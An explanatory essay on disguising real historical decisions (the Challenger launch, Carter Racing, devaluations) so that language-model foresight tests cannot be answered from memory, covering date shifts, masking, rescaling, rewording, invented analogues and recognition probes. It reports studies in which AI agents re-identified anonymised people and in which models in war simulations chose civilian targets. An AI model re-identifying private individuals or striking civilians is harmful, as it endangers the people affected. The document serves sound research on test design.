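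Shifting a date by whole years keeps the season, and the right number of years also keeps the weekday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so a given date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Tuesday 28 January 1986 can become Tuesday 28 January 1992, because the six years and one leap day between them move the weekday forward by exactly seven days. The nearest other years that work are 1975 and 1997. Siddiqui and Perera used shifts of this kind for their ten lightly disguised changes, where weekdays affect how many customers call.

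The six-year shift stops preserving days of the week after February, because 1992 was a leap year and 1986 was not. 1 March 1986 was a Saturday, but 1 March 1992 was a Sunday. A tester who needs dates after February can instead add 2,191 days to every date. This moves the launch to the same day as the six-year shift does, and it keeps every weekday the same because 2,191 days is exactly 313 weeks.

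A whole-year shift also leaves "28 January" in the file, and the day and month can identify a famous event as easily as the year can. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* describes a method for medical measurements that avoids this by shifting dates by a number of years and then adding or subtracting some days. If the extra days make up whole weeks, the weekday also stays the same. Adding 2,177 days to the Challenger dates, two weeks less than before, moves the launch to Tuesday 14 January 1992.

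The third method replaces dates with times relative to the decision, as Siddiqui and Perera did for their 23 more heavily disguised changes. Thiokol's managers, for example, decide at hour zero, the planned launch is 10 hours and 38 minutes later, and Boisjoly's memo is from six months before. The tester has to add any information the dates gave, such as the fact that it is midwinter, and ask for forecasts expressed in days after the decision.

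| Method | The launch becomes | Season |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of 180 days | Sunday 27 July 1986 | Summer |
| Six calendar years | Tuesday 28 January 1992 | Winter |
| Offset of 2,177 days | Tuesday 14 January 1992 | Winter |
| Relative time | The morning after the decision | The file must state it |

Relative time is the safest choice for most cases because it contains no false date that could mislead the model. However, it hides the period, which a forecaster may need to know. According to *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, the medical database MIMIC-IV disguises each patient's dates but separately gives the range of years in which the hospital stay fell. A tester could make a similar compromise by writing "in the 1980s or early 1990s".

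### What still gives the period away

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes software that replaces years, even though American privacy rules allow them to stay, because a note such as "CABG 1996", meaning a heart bypass in 1996, greatly narrows down who the patient could be. A description without a date can also reveal when an event happened, so changing the written dates may not hide the period.

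Changing the date on the Challenger file to January 1992 would not hide the real one. By then the real shuttle had flown more than 40 times and had lost a crew, so a file that mentions a shuttle with 24 safe flights behind it belongs to January 1986, whatever date is at the top. The fax would be plausible in 1992 but odd in 2012. In a file on a devaluation, a peg to the German mark shows that the euro has not yet replaced the mark, and wages or bread prices can narrow the period further. Even a minor figure may be enough to identify a place. Evert had six people try to identify the parties in ten court judgments. They could not identify any private individual, but the average rent in a local index led them to the right city.

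A date shift can also separate a case from events that the file never mentions. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* warns that shifting each patient's dates by a different amount makes it harder to study how a busy day in the hospital affected them all. Political decisions also depend on what else is happening at the time. If a tester moves a 1986 arms negotiation to 1992, a model that relies on the new date will treat the Soviet Union as already dissolved. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes an extreme version, in which patients' stays fall between 2100 and 2200 but keep their weekdays and rough seasons. Those dates are obviously not real, but a model asked to forecast a devaluation in 2150 would have little basis for inferring the state of the economy.

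### The SocietyBench procedure

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) automated most of these steps for foresight tests. They built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on banning TikTok, the threatened removal of the computer maker Super Micro from the NASDAQ stock exchange, and the Trump administration's tariffs. For each event, software collects news reports and posts from five social media platforms and arranges them in a timeline that separates facts from public opinion.

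The timeline is then cut at 25 dates. At each one, a model reads what came before and answers questions about what came next. Some questions ask for the probability that something will happen within a given period, and others ask when an event will happen. Answers to both are scored from 0 to 100, and a trivial strategy, such as always answering 50%, scores about 50. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, averaged 75.0.

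Before any model sees a timeline, the procedure disguises it as follows:

1. Software replaces every name in the event's table, longest match first. It moves all dates by one offset, drawn at random from the range between 180 days earlier and 180 days later.
2. It repairs doubled substitutions and garbled dates.
3. Three language models act as auditors and try to name the original event and its period. An answer counts as HIGH if it names the specific event, MID if it names only the class of event, and LOW if it is wrong. The highest of the three grades decides what happens next.
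4. At LOW, the audit ends. At MID, the procedure adds entries to the table, draws a new offset, or both, and then sends the revised text back to the auditors, for up to five rounds. At HIGH, it rejects the event.
5. A final consistency pass compares the disguised timeline with the original, by paragraph, by event and as a whole story, and repairs any damage while keeping the new names and dates.

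Wang and colleagues chose a maximum offset of 180 days, which they judged enough to defeat an exact search by date while keeping references to the seasons coherent. The claim about seasons is doubtful, because half of all offsets drawn this way are longer than 90 days, enough to move an event into another season, as in the Challenger example. This may matter less for a tariff or a stock exchange listing than for a launch, a harvest or a winter campaign. Because the offset never moves an event by more than about half a year, it also does little to hide the period in which the event happened.

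The paper is inconsistent about when an event may pass. In the pseudocode, only LOW ends the audit early. The paper's text requires only that no auditor still returns HIGH, so MID is also enough. The difference matters for an event that gets MID in all five rounds. After the fifth audit, the program changes the names or dates once more. With no rounds left, it sends this version to the consistency check without another audit.

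LOW may be too strict a target. A faithful account of a tariff dispute is recognisably about tariffs, so an auditor may name the class of event just from what the file describes. A disguise rated LOW by all three auditors might have hidden the decision as well as the event. A MID rating is more worrying if the class is narrow, such as "an American trade war of the 2020s", because the model can then guess the specific event.

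The consistency pass also comes after the last audit. It repairs damaged sentences with the original text at hand, so it could easily restore a phrase that identifies the event. Testers who use this procedure should send the finished text to the auditors again and reject it if any of them names the event.

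## Altering figures, rare details and wording

After every name is replaced and every date is turned into a relative time, the Challenger file still describes a crewed, reusable spacecraft that has flown safely 24 times, uses boosters built in segments, and is due to launch on a freezing morning. Each of these details is a quasi-identifier, which is a detail other than a name that helps to single out the event, alone or combined with others. Only one event fits the whole description, although many organisations have taken risks in cold weather and many machines have failed because of a seal.

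Privacy researchers often require every combination of details in a set of records to fit at least *k* people, a rule called *k*-anonymity. A tester can't apply it directly, because nobody has a complete list of past decisions to count matches in. Some events are also much more famous than others, so if three fit a description and one of them is the Challenger disaster, a model will probably think of Challenger.

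Removing names does little to disguise a text that keeps many other details. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 interviews with professionals about how they work with AI. After a standard program had removed names and similar identifiers, AI agents with web search still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers, depending on the model. The researchers had picked these interviews because an agent could identify the speaker from the original, so the rate for a random interview would be much lower. A model in a foresight test usually has no search engine, but it knows far more about the Challenger disaster than about an ordinary professional.

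The study also shows how to find the details that need changing. When a rewriting program worked from a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth, agents identified 3 to 14 speakers. When a model with web search first looked for other details that could identify each speaker, agents identified 0 to 7. Before editing a case file, a tester can likewise ask a model with web search which details point to the event.

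### Deleting and generalising

A tester can delete details that played no part in the decision. If the Challenger file mentions that a teacher was in the crew, the tester can cut this, because nobody brought it up in that evening's discussion. Cutting the 24 safe flights would be a mistake, because they were a reason for confidence and the file would make disaster seem more likely without them.

The tester also has to cut anything that would let a reader work out the deleted detail. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a model rates stock analysts' reports without seeing the target price, which is the price the analyst expects the share to reach. The researchers masked the target price and any phrase announcing a change to it. They also masked the percentage gain it implied, since a share at $50 with a forecast gain of 20% has a target of $60. They kept the analysts'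 other forecasts and their reasoning. In the Challenger file, deleting the number of earlier flights would achieve nothing if a table with one row per flight stayed in.

Generalising states a fact in a vaguer form. "O-rings" is so closely tied to the Challenger disaster that a tester might write "flexible seals" instead. But the engineers were worried because rubber stiffens in the cold, so the file should say "flexible seals that stiffen in the cold". Otherwise the model will have no reason to take the cold forecast into account.

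A vague description can still identify its subject. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can predict which company founders will succeed, describes an early attempt at disguise that failed. Without giving names, the profile described the founder as an early employee of a start-up that worked on digital PCR (a laboratory method for measuring DNA) and later sold for over $150 million, and then as a vice president at a consumer genetics company later worth over $3 billion. OpenAI's o3 model, using web search, named the founder in under two minutes by looking for someone who had worked at both QuantaLife and 23andMe. It treated the apparently wrong order of the two jobs as an error in the data, so an apparent contradiction may not be enough to stop a model from identifying someone.

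Generalising can also remove useful information. Li, Wen and Li measured the share of links between a speaker's background and views that a reader could still recover. It was about 96% after simple name removal and 72 to 76% after their most protective rewriting. The rewriting left the views almost intact, so most of the loss came from the background. That loss may be acceptable in an interview about AI, but the background to a decision is often the evidence behind it. For example, a finance minister's choice to devalue is hard to understand without knowing the state of the reserves.

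### Grouping values into ranges

A range hides an exact figure while keeping its rough size. "24 safe flights" can become "between 20 and 30 safe flights". The range must be narrow enough to preserve any difference that mattered to the argument. If the tester replaces every temperature under 60°F with "below 60°F", the 26°F forecast for the Challenger launch looks the same as the 53°F of the coldest earlier flight. This removes the engineers' main point, which was that the launch would be far colder than any before it.

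VCBench disguises founders mainly by deleting details and replacing exact figures with ranges, and its makers measured the effect. It contains 9,000 profiles of people who founded companies, mostly in the United States between 2010 and 2018. A model is given a founder's education and career before the company was founded and predicts whether the company will succeed. Success means a sale or stock-market flotation at over $500 million, or raising more than that from investors. In the dataset, 810 of the founders (9%) succeeded, compared with about 1.9% in reality.

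Chen and colleagues removed the names of people and companies, along with places and dates. They replaced each university with its position in an international ranking and the dates of each job with a range of years, such as "2-3 years". They gave the value of any company the founder had sold as a band, such as $15 million to $50 million. They also reduced 314 industry labels to 61, each covering at least ten founders. They kept a change only if it made founders harder to identify and preserved what a forecaster would need.

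To test the disguise, they asked two models to name 300 of the successful founders. These were the hardest to hide, since smaller trials suggested that models identified unsuccessful founders about a third as often.

| Version of the profile | Identified by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | Identified by DeepSeek-R1, without search |
|---|---|---|
| Only the founder's name hidden | 77.0% | 17.2% |
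| Company and university names also removed | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| University rankings added in bands | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| Exact university rankings added | 12.7% | not reported |
| Final version | 15.1% | 1.3% |

Most of the fall came with the second version, so the table is better evidence for removing the names of institutions than for using any particular ranges. The further drop from 18.3% to 15.1% is about ten founders. Oddly, Gemini identified fewer founders from exact rankings than from bands. The models' written reasoning showed that they often looked up current rankings and were misled because these differed from the ones in the profiles. This mismatch was a lucky accident, and the difference of about eight founders may be due to chance.

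The column without search is closer to a normal foresight test. The two columns come from different models, so search alone does not explain the gap between them. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one may know more about the same founders.

Chen and colleagues also removed any founder whom models had identified at least twice. This reduces leakage but changes the sample, because the founders who are easiest to identify have unusual careers and probably the greatest successes. Without them, a model's score measures how well it judges less distinctive founders and may not apply to the exceptional ones, whom investors most want to find. Similarly, a tester who drops every historical case that a model recognises will lose the wars and financial crashes and be left with cases such as administrative disputes.

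Models also predicted success less well from the disguised profiles. o3 identified 20.6% of the successful founders when only the founder's name was hidden, and 7.0% when the profiles were fully disguised. GPT-4o's share fell only from 20.0% to 16.2%, but the proportion of its picks who had succeeded fell from 45.8% to 29.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that memory explains most of the difference. They may be right, but the disguise also removed the names of former employers, from which any investor could learn something about a founder. These scores don't show how much each effect contributed to the drop.

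### Multiplying figures by a hidden factor

To rescale a case, the tester multiplies its figures by a secret number. Siddiqui and Perera did this for the 23 organisational changes that they disguised more heavily. They multiplied all counts by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.0 and all durations by another between 0.7 and 1.4, drawing a new pair of factors for each source of cases.

Suppose a call centre has eight staff who each work 40 hours a week, and the tester multiplies counts by 1.5 and durations by 1.3:

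| | Real | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a week | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Callers who hang up | 600 | 900 |
| Share who hang up | 15% | 15% |
| Average wait | 100 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average length of an answered call | 300 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Staff | 8 | 12 |

The share of callers who hang up stays the same because both counts grew by the same factor. An absolute threshold, however, no longer fits the scaled figures. If the centre must pay a fine when the average wait passes two minutes, the real centre is within the limit and the disguised one is over it. The tester can fix this by raising the limit to 156 seconds, but only if the limit appears in the file, because a model that knows the rule from elsewhere will still apply the two-minute limit.

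Quantities that combine counts and durations cause a less obvious problem. The real staff spend about 283 hours a week on answered calls and have 320 hours available, so they can just cope. In the disguised centre, answered calls take about 553 hours a week, but 12 people working 40 hours each provide only 480. A sensible model would forecast a crisis that the real centre never faced. The tester would have to lengthen the working week to 52 hours to restore the balance, which would cause other problems.

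Small counts are also hard to alter. In the Challenger flight records, all four of the coldest flights had damage to the field joints. Doubling the counts gives eight out of eight, which is the same percentage but much stronger evidence. Multiplying them by 1.5 turns the three warmer flights with damage into 4.5, which is not a possible number of flights.

Some quantities, such as temperature, should not be rescaled. Multiplying the forecast of 26°F by 1.3 gives 34°F, which is above freezing. Multiplying the same temperature in Celsius, about −3°C, gives −4°C, which is colder than before. The results differ because zero is an arbitrary point on both scales. Ice and rubber would also behave differently at the new temperature. The depths of damage to the rings are easier to rescale. If the tester multiplies both the cuts that the rings survived in tests and the worst erosion in flight by 1.2,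 the cuts are still more than twice as deep.

Rescaling preserves ratios, so it cannot hide a famous one. When Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 in 1967, the pound lost 14.3% of its value against the dollar, and that percentage is the same whatever factor the tester uses. A model that works out the true value of one figure can divide to find the factor and recover every other figure that shares it. The tester also has to convert the model's forecasts back. If the factor is 1.5, a forecast that 1,200 callers will hang up in the disguised call centre means 800 in the real one.

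### Replacing a detail with a false one

A false detail can lead a model away from the event, while a deletion only gives it fewer clues. False details are safest when the people involved would still have argued in the same way and the outcome would have been the same. Moving the Thiokol call from the evening to the afternoon probably meets both conditions, if the tester also adjusts the hours left before the launch. Changing the seals from rubber to metal does not, because the argument was about how rubber behaves in the cold.

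A false detail may also point to a different real event. If a tester hides a European devaluation by changing the currency peg from the German mark to the dollar, the case may look like Argentina in 2002. The model could then predict what happened in Argentina, and its error would come from memory rather than poor foresight.

Statisticians have long protected survey data by exchanging values between records, which can keep the overall totals correct but make individual records unreliable. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) adapts this to text by swapping similar names between documents, so that a language model cannot tell where a document came from. The approach suits research on a whole collection better than a foresight test, which scores each forecast against the outcome of one case.

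### Rewording the text

A model may also recognise a case from its wording. Boisjoly's "catastrophe of the highest order" and Mason's remark about the two hats appear in many accounts of the Challenger accident. A tester can paraphrase them but must keep their force. "Mason asked Lund to decide as a manager rather than as an engineer" keeps the pressure on Lund, while "Mason invited Lund to reconsider" loses most of it.

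Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic combined paraphrasing with masking in a procedure they call entity neutering. They designed it for financial texts, to stop a model from using what it knows about a company's later fortunes. *Anonymization and Information Loss* applies a version of it to transcripts of calls between companies and investors, in these steps:

1. A language model replaces names and other identifying terms with placeholders.
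2. A second model tries to name the company and the date of the call. The text fails if the guessed name is close enough to the real one, with a score of at least 75 out of 100 on a measure of how similar two strings of text are, or if the guessed date is within seven days of the true one.
3. If the text fails, the first model paraphrases it. "Speaking first today", for example, becomes "We will begin today with remarks from", and "SEC", the American financial regulator, becomes "the regulatory body".
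4. The second model tries again. If it succeeds, a new round begins with stronger masking, up to a limit of three rounds.

According to Mullins, models identified the company no more often than chance after neutering, in a sample of over 500,000 news articles. The version of neutering in *Anonymization and Information Loss* stops after three rounds and keeps the last text even if it still fails. A few failures matter little among hundreds of thousands of articles, but a tester with 30 cases should reject any that fail.

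The matching rule would also need to change for historical events. A company has one official name, but a model might call the same launch "the Challenger disaster", "STS-51-L" or "the 1986 shuttle accident". A program that only compares spelling would mark some of these correct answers wrong and accept the text as disguised. A person, or another model told to judge the meaning, has to decide whether the guess is right.

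Rewording can also stop a reader from finding the original with a search engine. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes a method for doing this and applies it to 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Even after software has removed the names from a judgment, searching for a short phrase that occurs nowhere else in the collection will lead back to it. The method indexes which phrases occur in which judgments, finds phrases of up to seven words that appear in only one, and has a language model rewrite them. It repeats this to remove all such phrases, but a few survive when the model cannot find another wording.

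In a test on 252 judgments, about 60% of the unique phrases survived when Lison and Anderson simply asked the model to rewrite whole texts, but only 0.1% survived when they gave it a list of the phrases to change. Phrases that are common on their own can still identify a judgment in combination, however, and 43% of the links from single phrases or combinations of up to three remained. A further version that also broke up these combinations reduced this to 0.2%, but required heavier editing.

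Some of the edits changed the meaning. In one case about a Polish prisoner, the model turned "battery and robbery" into "assault and theft", although theft, unlike robbery, need not involve force or threats. It also turned "particularly depraved" into a phrase about extreme insensitivity. Automatic similarity measures still gave the rewritten judgments average scores of about 0.95 or higher, where 1 means identical. A tester therefore needs to compare the two texts by eye, especially any wording about how certain someone was. Changing "recommends against launching" to "has reservations about launching", for example, would hide the fact that the managers overruled a recommendation.

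A tester has no index of a model's training data, but can search the web for the finished file's most distinctive phrases and rewrite any that bring up the event. This protects only against recognition by wording. A model could still recognise a fully reworded Challenger file from the story it tells. Lison and Anderson point out that someone could still match two documents by their meaning, and that preventing this would mean changing the content so much that it no longer corresponded to the original.

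## Moving the decision into an invented setting

To remove even the spacecraft, the frost and the seal from the Challenger file, the tester can write a fictional analogue, a new story in another setting. Masking changes only the labels in a text, while an analogue changes everything except the relations in the original decision: who depended on whom, which evidence supported which fear, and what would cause what. For example, "the company that made the part advised against using it, and its biggest customer objected" describes Thiokol and NASA, but could equally describe a firm that supplies brakes to a railway.

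A tester who scores forecasts about an invented analogue against the real outcome assumes that the same causes are at work in both cases. Masking mostly avoids this assumption. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) describes how people make the same inference when they predict from historical analogies. They reason that situation X led to outcome Y and today's situation resembles X, so it will lead to something like Y. That conclusion follows only if the causes at work in X are also at work today.

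### Building the analogue

The tester can work in this order:

1. List the actors, what each of them wanted and knew, and who could overrule whom.
2. List the options open at the time and what each would have cost.
3. List the evidence on both sides, and how strong each item seemed.
4. List the pressures, such as deadlines, money and publicity.
5. Write down the causal links between the decision and its outcome, one to a sentence. For Challenger, these include "cold stiffens the seal" and "a stiff seal moves too slowly to close the gap".
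6. Look for a setting in which those sentences stay true when the nouns change, and find a counterpart there for everything on the lists.
7. Mark whatever has no counterpart. If the outcome depended on it, look for another setting.

The causal links come from the answer key, so they belong in the tester's notes, not the story. The characters should be as unsure about the seal as Thiokol's engineers were.

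The invented setting should be chosen to fit the causes of the original decision, rather than the causes being changed to suit a vivid setting. To match the physical causes in the Challenger case, a setting needs a flexible seal, a sudden rise in pressure and unusual cold. A chemical plant that is about to restart a high-pressure reactor after a night of frost has all of these, and the seals could come from a separate company that wants to keep the plant's business. But a model might recognise this version because it is still a story about cold rubber seals. A story about a motor-racing team is further from the original but loses more of the causes.

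### Carter Racing

Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote the Carter Racing case for business students in 1988. Their *Speed Ventures* (2021) retells the story under new names. BJ James, who owns a racing team with a sibling, has an hour to decide whether to run the car at Pocono. The engine has failed in seven of the season's 24 races. Pat Edwards, the engine mechanic, suspects that cold weather damages the head gasket, a seal between two large parts of the engine. Robin Burns, the chief mechanic, disagrees because the gasket has failed in warm weather too.

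| | Challenger | *Speed Ventures* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Four managers at Thiokol, then NASA | BJ James |
| Who fears the cold | Boisjoly and other engineers | A mechanic who left school at 16 |
| Suspect part | Rubber O-rings | Head gasket |
| Record | Field-joint damage on 7 of 24 flights, all of which returned safely | Gasket failure in 7 of 24 races, each with the loss of the engine |
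| Coldest earlier attempt | 53°F (12°C) | 53°F |
| Temperature on the day | 26°F (−3°C) forecast | 40°F (4°C) |
| Warm-weather counterexample | Soot at 75°F (24°C) | A lost engine at 75°F |
| Source of pressure | NASA, a major customer | A tyre company offering $1 million a year |
| Worst loss | Seven lives | Money and sponsors |
| Backup | A second O-ring | None |

The case keeps the central flaw in the argument. Burns sends James a chart of the races in which the gasket failed, which shows failures across the whole range of temperatures. The chart omits the 17 races without a gasket failure, just as the managers on the Thiokol call looked only at flights with damage.

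The biggest change, and one that is easy to overlook, is that the racing version turns seven incidents of seal damage into outright failures. Before Challenger, NASA had never lost a shuttle to damaged seals, so a forecaster began with no losses in 24 flights. In the racing version, a forecaster who ignores temperature would still put the risk of failure at 29%, which makes disaster easier to predict. The temperature gap is also smaller, which makes disaster harder to predict. The race is only 13°F colder than any before it, while the forecast for the launch was 27°F below the temperature of the coldest earlier joint. There is no reason to expect the two changes to cancel out.

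Changing the stakes from lives to money affects the decision more than it affects the forecast. In the case, withdrawing would leave the team $42,500 in debt, while a good finish could bring in a sponsor for the next season. An owner might sensibly accept a risk of engine failure that nobody would accept if a crew's lives were at stake. A tester should therefore ask for the probability that the gasket will fail, because the answer to "should they race?" also depends on attitude to risk.

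Published results with people have this weakness. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave a modified version of Carter Racing to graduate business students in Paris to test whether a training game reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Their version included a chart of the races without failures, but drew it to a different scale from the chart of failures. A student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

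The case is evidently hard even with all the data provided, although some students may have expected the engine to fail and taken the risk anyway. Nobody gave a comparable group the shuttle version, so the experiment also can't show whether people judge the two settings the same way.

Carter Racing would be a poor choice for testing a language model. It keeps the figures 24, 7, 53°F and 75°F from the original decision, and together with a seal and a cold morning they make Challenger easy to recognise. A model may also have been trained on the case and its solution. Sellier and colleagues renamed and altered the case so that students could not find the solution online, and excluded 26 people who were not certain that it was new to them. They then put their version on a public website with their data, so models trained since may have seen it too. A tester needs a new analogue and has to keep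 it off the internet.

### Whether the real outcome is still the right answer

The race at Pocono is invented, so it has no real outcome. The only reason to mark "the engine fails" as correct is that an O-ring seal failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and that is a good reason only if cold would affect the engine's gasket the same way it affected the O-ring.

Rubber stiffens in the cold in any setting, but the racing story has no rubber seal and needs a different physical cause. In the second part of the case, Brittain and Sitkin have Edwards explain that the engine's head and block expand at different rates, and that this, together with pressure from the turbocharger during warm-up, seems to break the gasket. Edwards says he is unsure. His explanation is plausible, but a model that knows about engines has reasons to doubt it that no one at Thiokol had. Ordinary cars start at 40°F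 every day, and the mechanics might be able to warm the engine more gently before the race, whereas the booster joint had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. A model that forecasts a race without engine failure for these reasons may be reasoning well about engines, but its forecast would be scored as wrong. The chemical plant version avoids most of this problem because it keeps the rubber seal, and an engineer could check the rest.

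Institutional causes depend on how an organisation is structured. Galinsky and Kray note in *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know* that the Presidential Commission saw poor sharing of information as an important contributor to the disaster. In *Speed Ventures* the mechanic talks directly to the owner. This does no harm if the question is whether the gasket will fail, but it removes the cause of the outcome if the question is whether a warning will reach the person who needs it. To keep that cause, an analogue needs at least two organisations, several levels of management and some custom about which worries are reported to senior managers.

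An analogue can preserve some outcomes of a decision and lose others. Suppose a tester moves a currency devaluation to a remote mining town, where the company pays its workers in tokens and decides to cut what each token is worth in outside money. Imported goods in the town's shop should become more expensive, as they did in the real country, so the tester can still score a forecast of whether prices rise or fall. But if parliament voted the real government out over the devaluation, that outcome has no equivalent in the town, which has no parliament to remove the company's directors. The tester then has to drop any question about the government's fall, or add a body that can dismiss the directors and explain in the story how it works.

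Outcomes that depended on particular people are the hardest to move into an invented setting. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino designed a scenario of an American war with Iran to resemble President Truman's 1945 decision to use the atomic bomb on Japan. The scenario suits surveys about whether people would approve of such an attack, because opinions don't have to be checked against a known outcome. But it would make a bad foresight test. Japan's leading ministers and commanders were evenly split over the terms of surrender, and Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock, which is very little evidence of what a government in Tehran would do.

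A tester could give the invented country a ruler with Hirohito's standing and inclinations, but only as far as Truman's advisers knew of them. Adding what historians learned later would give away the outcome, and leaving the ruler out would remove the cause of that outcome. The Challenger case has a smaller version of this problem. Robert Lund gave way after his superior told him to think like a manager, but another vice president might not have. Where so much depended on one person, a good forecaster should have thought several outcomes possible, and an analogue keeps that uncertainty in addition to any it introduces.

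### Invented and anonymised states

Studies that use language models to simulate war and diplomacy often hide or invent the countries involved, though for different purposes. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, used models including GPT-4 and Claude 2 to simulate the lead-up to both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. Each model received a profile of one country and news of a triggering event, then chose among actions such as mobilising its army, proposing an alliance and declaring war. The researchers compared the results with history, so a model that simply replayed the real events could have undermined the comparison. They report anonymising the country names and making small changes to the historical facts, which they intended to have no material effect on the simulation.

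The sample prompts in the body of their paper use the real names, perhaps for the reader's convenience. They show how much identifying detail would remain if only the names changed. Britain's profile describes a small island with large colonies, 46 million people, 13.6% of the world's economic output, and a navy bigger than the next two combined. The crisis begins when assassins kill an archduke. A model would hardly need the names to think of 1914 unless the small changes also altered these details. This approach is closer to masking with a few false details than to a fictional analogue. A fictional analogue might turn the great powers into trading companies that have promised to defend one another's ports. The tester would then have to consider whether companies would go to war over such promises as readily as empires did.

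A scenario with no real event behind it is a different kind of test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. The study measures the models' conduct rather than marking their choices against a correct answer, because Drinkall argues that strategic decisions rarely have just one. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which breaks a basic rule of the law of war, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 0.90.

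Such results help show how a model might behave if an army consulted it. They can't show whether the model foresees the consequences of its choices, because whatever follows a strike in a simulation is also invented. Recognition is less of a worry, since there is no recorded outcome for the model to remember. In a foresight test, an analogue becomes this kind of invented scenario once the tester changes something the outcome depended on. The tester can easily miss this, because they still have an answer key and can calculate a score.

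### Associations that come with the new setting

The superficial details of an invented setting can change the answer even if the setting preserves every cause. Thomas Gilovich showed this with people in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played in the same position. In a third experiment, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to historical events influenced their recommendations.

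These experiments used small groups of people who made ratings and recommendations, and did not test forecasts by language models. But the third is close to what a tester does with an analogue, and it suggests that readers still associate an invented country with real events. If the chemical plant in the tester's story is in India and makes pesticides, a model may predict mass deaths because the details resemble the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal.

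Ghilani and colleagues tested the effect on predictions directly. In two of their four experiments, people read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles had helped cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read a news article that described the American approach to nuclear talks with Iran as either tough or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. The researchers expected more pessimistic forecasts when the American approach matched the one blamed for the war.

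Across all four experiments, the effect was in that direction but tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations. It was about 0.24 among people who knew less than most about the current situation. Everything a reader knows about an invented country comes from the file, so an analogue may be more open to this influence than the average suggests. This is a guess, because the experiments used human participants and real countries.

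Readers also fill in what a description leaves out. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) surveyed people in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine about the use of force by unnamed countries, and found that about 20% of them had specific countries in mind. Political Violence at Glance's *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity* (2019) describes an experiment in which people read about a possible attack on another country. Those who read a short text that called the country an autocracy were the least likely to think that most of its people were white and Christian. The researchers suspected that this assumption about the population, rather than the type of government, explained part of the support for attacking it. Likewise, if a tester writes "a military government" into an analogue, the model may infer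 a continent, a religion and a level of wealth. It is better to state such facts wherever they could affect the outcome.

A tester can look for these effects by writing the same decision into two or three unrelated settings and asking for a forecast in each. Drinkall similarly placed the simulated crises in three regions of the world, partly to check for regional bias. If a model gives the seal a 70% chance of failing in a chemical plant and 20% in a submarine, and an engineer sees no physical reason for the gap, the settings are affecting the answer. Similar forecasts are more reassuring, but all the versions may leave out the same cause. For example, if every worried engineer in the plant, the submarine and the racing team can speak directly to the person in charge, all three versions omit the reason Aldrich never heard about the seals.

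## Testing whether models still recognise the case

A tester who has spent days turning Thiokol into Harlow Denning is a poor judge of the disguise, because every sentence reminds them of the original. The usual check is a recognition probe, in which the tester separately asks a model to name the real event behind the disguised case. Probes often show that the disguise has failed. When Siddiqui and Perera first probed their 38 candidate changes, at least one model flagged 37 of them.

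### Asking the question

The probe needs a session separate from the forecast. If the tester asks for the event first, the model learns from the question that there is a real event to look for. If the forecast comes first, the model can see its own prediction of a disaster when it guesses the event.

The tester can tell the model that the text describes a real decision with names and details changed, then ask it to name the one event the text most probably describes and give the probability that this answer is right. The model has to give a best guess even if it is unsure, because the tester cannot tell a refusal from a failure to recognise the case.

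The difference can be large. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) asked AI agents to identify the people behind anonymised interviews. Adding an instruction not to identify anyone cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, and two of the twelve set-ups then named nobody. In one of those two, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the right person's name still turned up in the web searches for 62% of the interviews.

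Asking models how confident they are helps separate firm identifications from guesses. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18 to 45% of all the names the agents proposed were right, compared with 89 to 97% of those they marked as high or very high confidence. The labels do not mean the same thing in every model. Without search, Kimi K3 was seldom confident, but it was right more than 93% of the time when it was. DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked 60% of its candidates as high confidence or better, and only 55% of its "very high" ones were right. Testers should therefore check each model's labels on cases where recognition is certain. They should also count hesitant correct answers, since a hunch that the text is about Challenger may be enough to influence a forecast.

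A model can recognise a case when asked one question but not another, so the tester should use several prompts. One can ask for the event, and another for the country, the decade and the kind of organisation. A third can offer a short list of real events that includes the right one. Picking an event from a list is easier than naming it unaided, so the model may recognise one that it couldn't name in response to the first prompt.

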